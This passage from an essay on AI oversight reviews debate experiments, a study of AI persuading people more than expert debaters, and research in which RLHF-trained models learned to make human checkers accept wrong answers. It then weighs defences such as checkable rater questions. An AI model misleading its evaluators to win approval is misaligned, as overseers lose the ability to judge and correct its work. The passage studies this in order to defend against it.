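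A single adviser can mislead, so other researchers had two advisers argue for opposite answers. In a 2022 experiment by Parrish and colleagues, reading one argument for each answer didn't help people answer difficult comprehension questions. Longer debates worked better. Michael and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about a story, and the judge could read only the passages the debaters quoted. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing from one adviser, who might be defending the wrong answer. When Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters, human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any debate.

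In these tests, the judges lacked information more than skill. Anyone can understand the decisive sentence once a debater quotes it, but a judge who can't follow a mathematical proof learns much less from seeing one line of it.

How much debate helps judges can also depend on their existing beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues asked people to assess claims about COVID-19 after hearing from either two opposing AI advisers or one. Debate improved accuracy by 10% overall. The gain was 15.2% for people with mainstream views on the subject but only 4.7% for sceptics, even though sceptics had the most errors to correct.

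### A system that persuades its judges

The main objection to oversight by a crowd is that a capable system may persuade the judges even when it is wrong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive current models are in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. The debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, but it still beat them by 4.1 points.

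The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Listeners' sense that a speaker had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the speaker's claims that were false.

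These participants were giving opinions on policy, not checking an AI's work, and the researchers had told the AI to persuade them. The effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later. That decline would do little to protect oversight, though, because misled raters would already have voted.

A model can also learn to persuade without being told to. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval and then gave people a few minutes to check the models' answers. Training didn't make the answers more correct, but it made people more likely to accept wrong ones, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming.

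One reply is to recruit diverse raters and require them to agree, as Community Notes does. This blocks arguments that appeal to only one side. It is much less effective against a system that persuades everybody. Hackenburg and colleagues found a significant AI advantage in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological groups they examined. In the four-rater example, a false note that convinced all four raters would score the same as note C.

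Another reply is to keep votes independent, which stops one persuaded rater from influencing the rest but may not stop them all from making the same mistake if they read the same misleading argument. To prevent that, some raters would have to answer before seeing the model's argument, or hear from a second model with an incentive to expose the first one's errors. Khan and colleagues found, encouragingly, that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Persuasive skill seems to help judges reach the truth when both sides have it and the judges can check their quotations.

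The most promising reply is to ask raters questions whose answers they can check. A confident tone can sway their answers to "Is this note helpful?", but they can answer "Does the linked article give this figure?" by opening the link. Raters can also run a program on test cases, and gold questions can show how many errors raters catch. Limiting the length of the model's argument would give them time to check each claim. Raters can still check every part and miss a problem with the whole, as when Ought's judges approved accurate quotations that left out necessary context. Overseers also have to decide some things they can't look up, such as whether a joke needs a correction.
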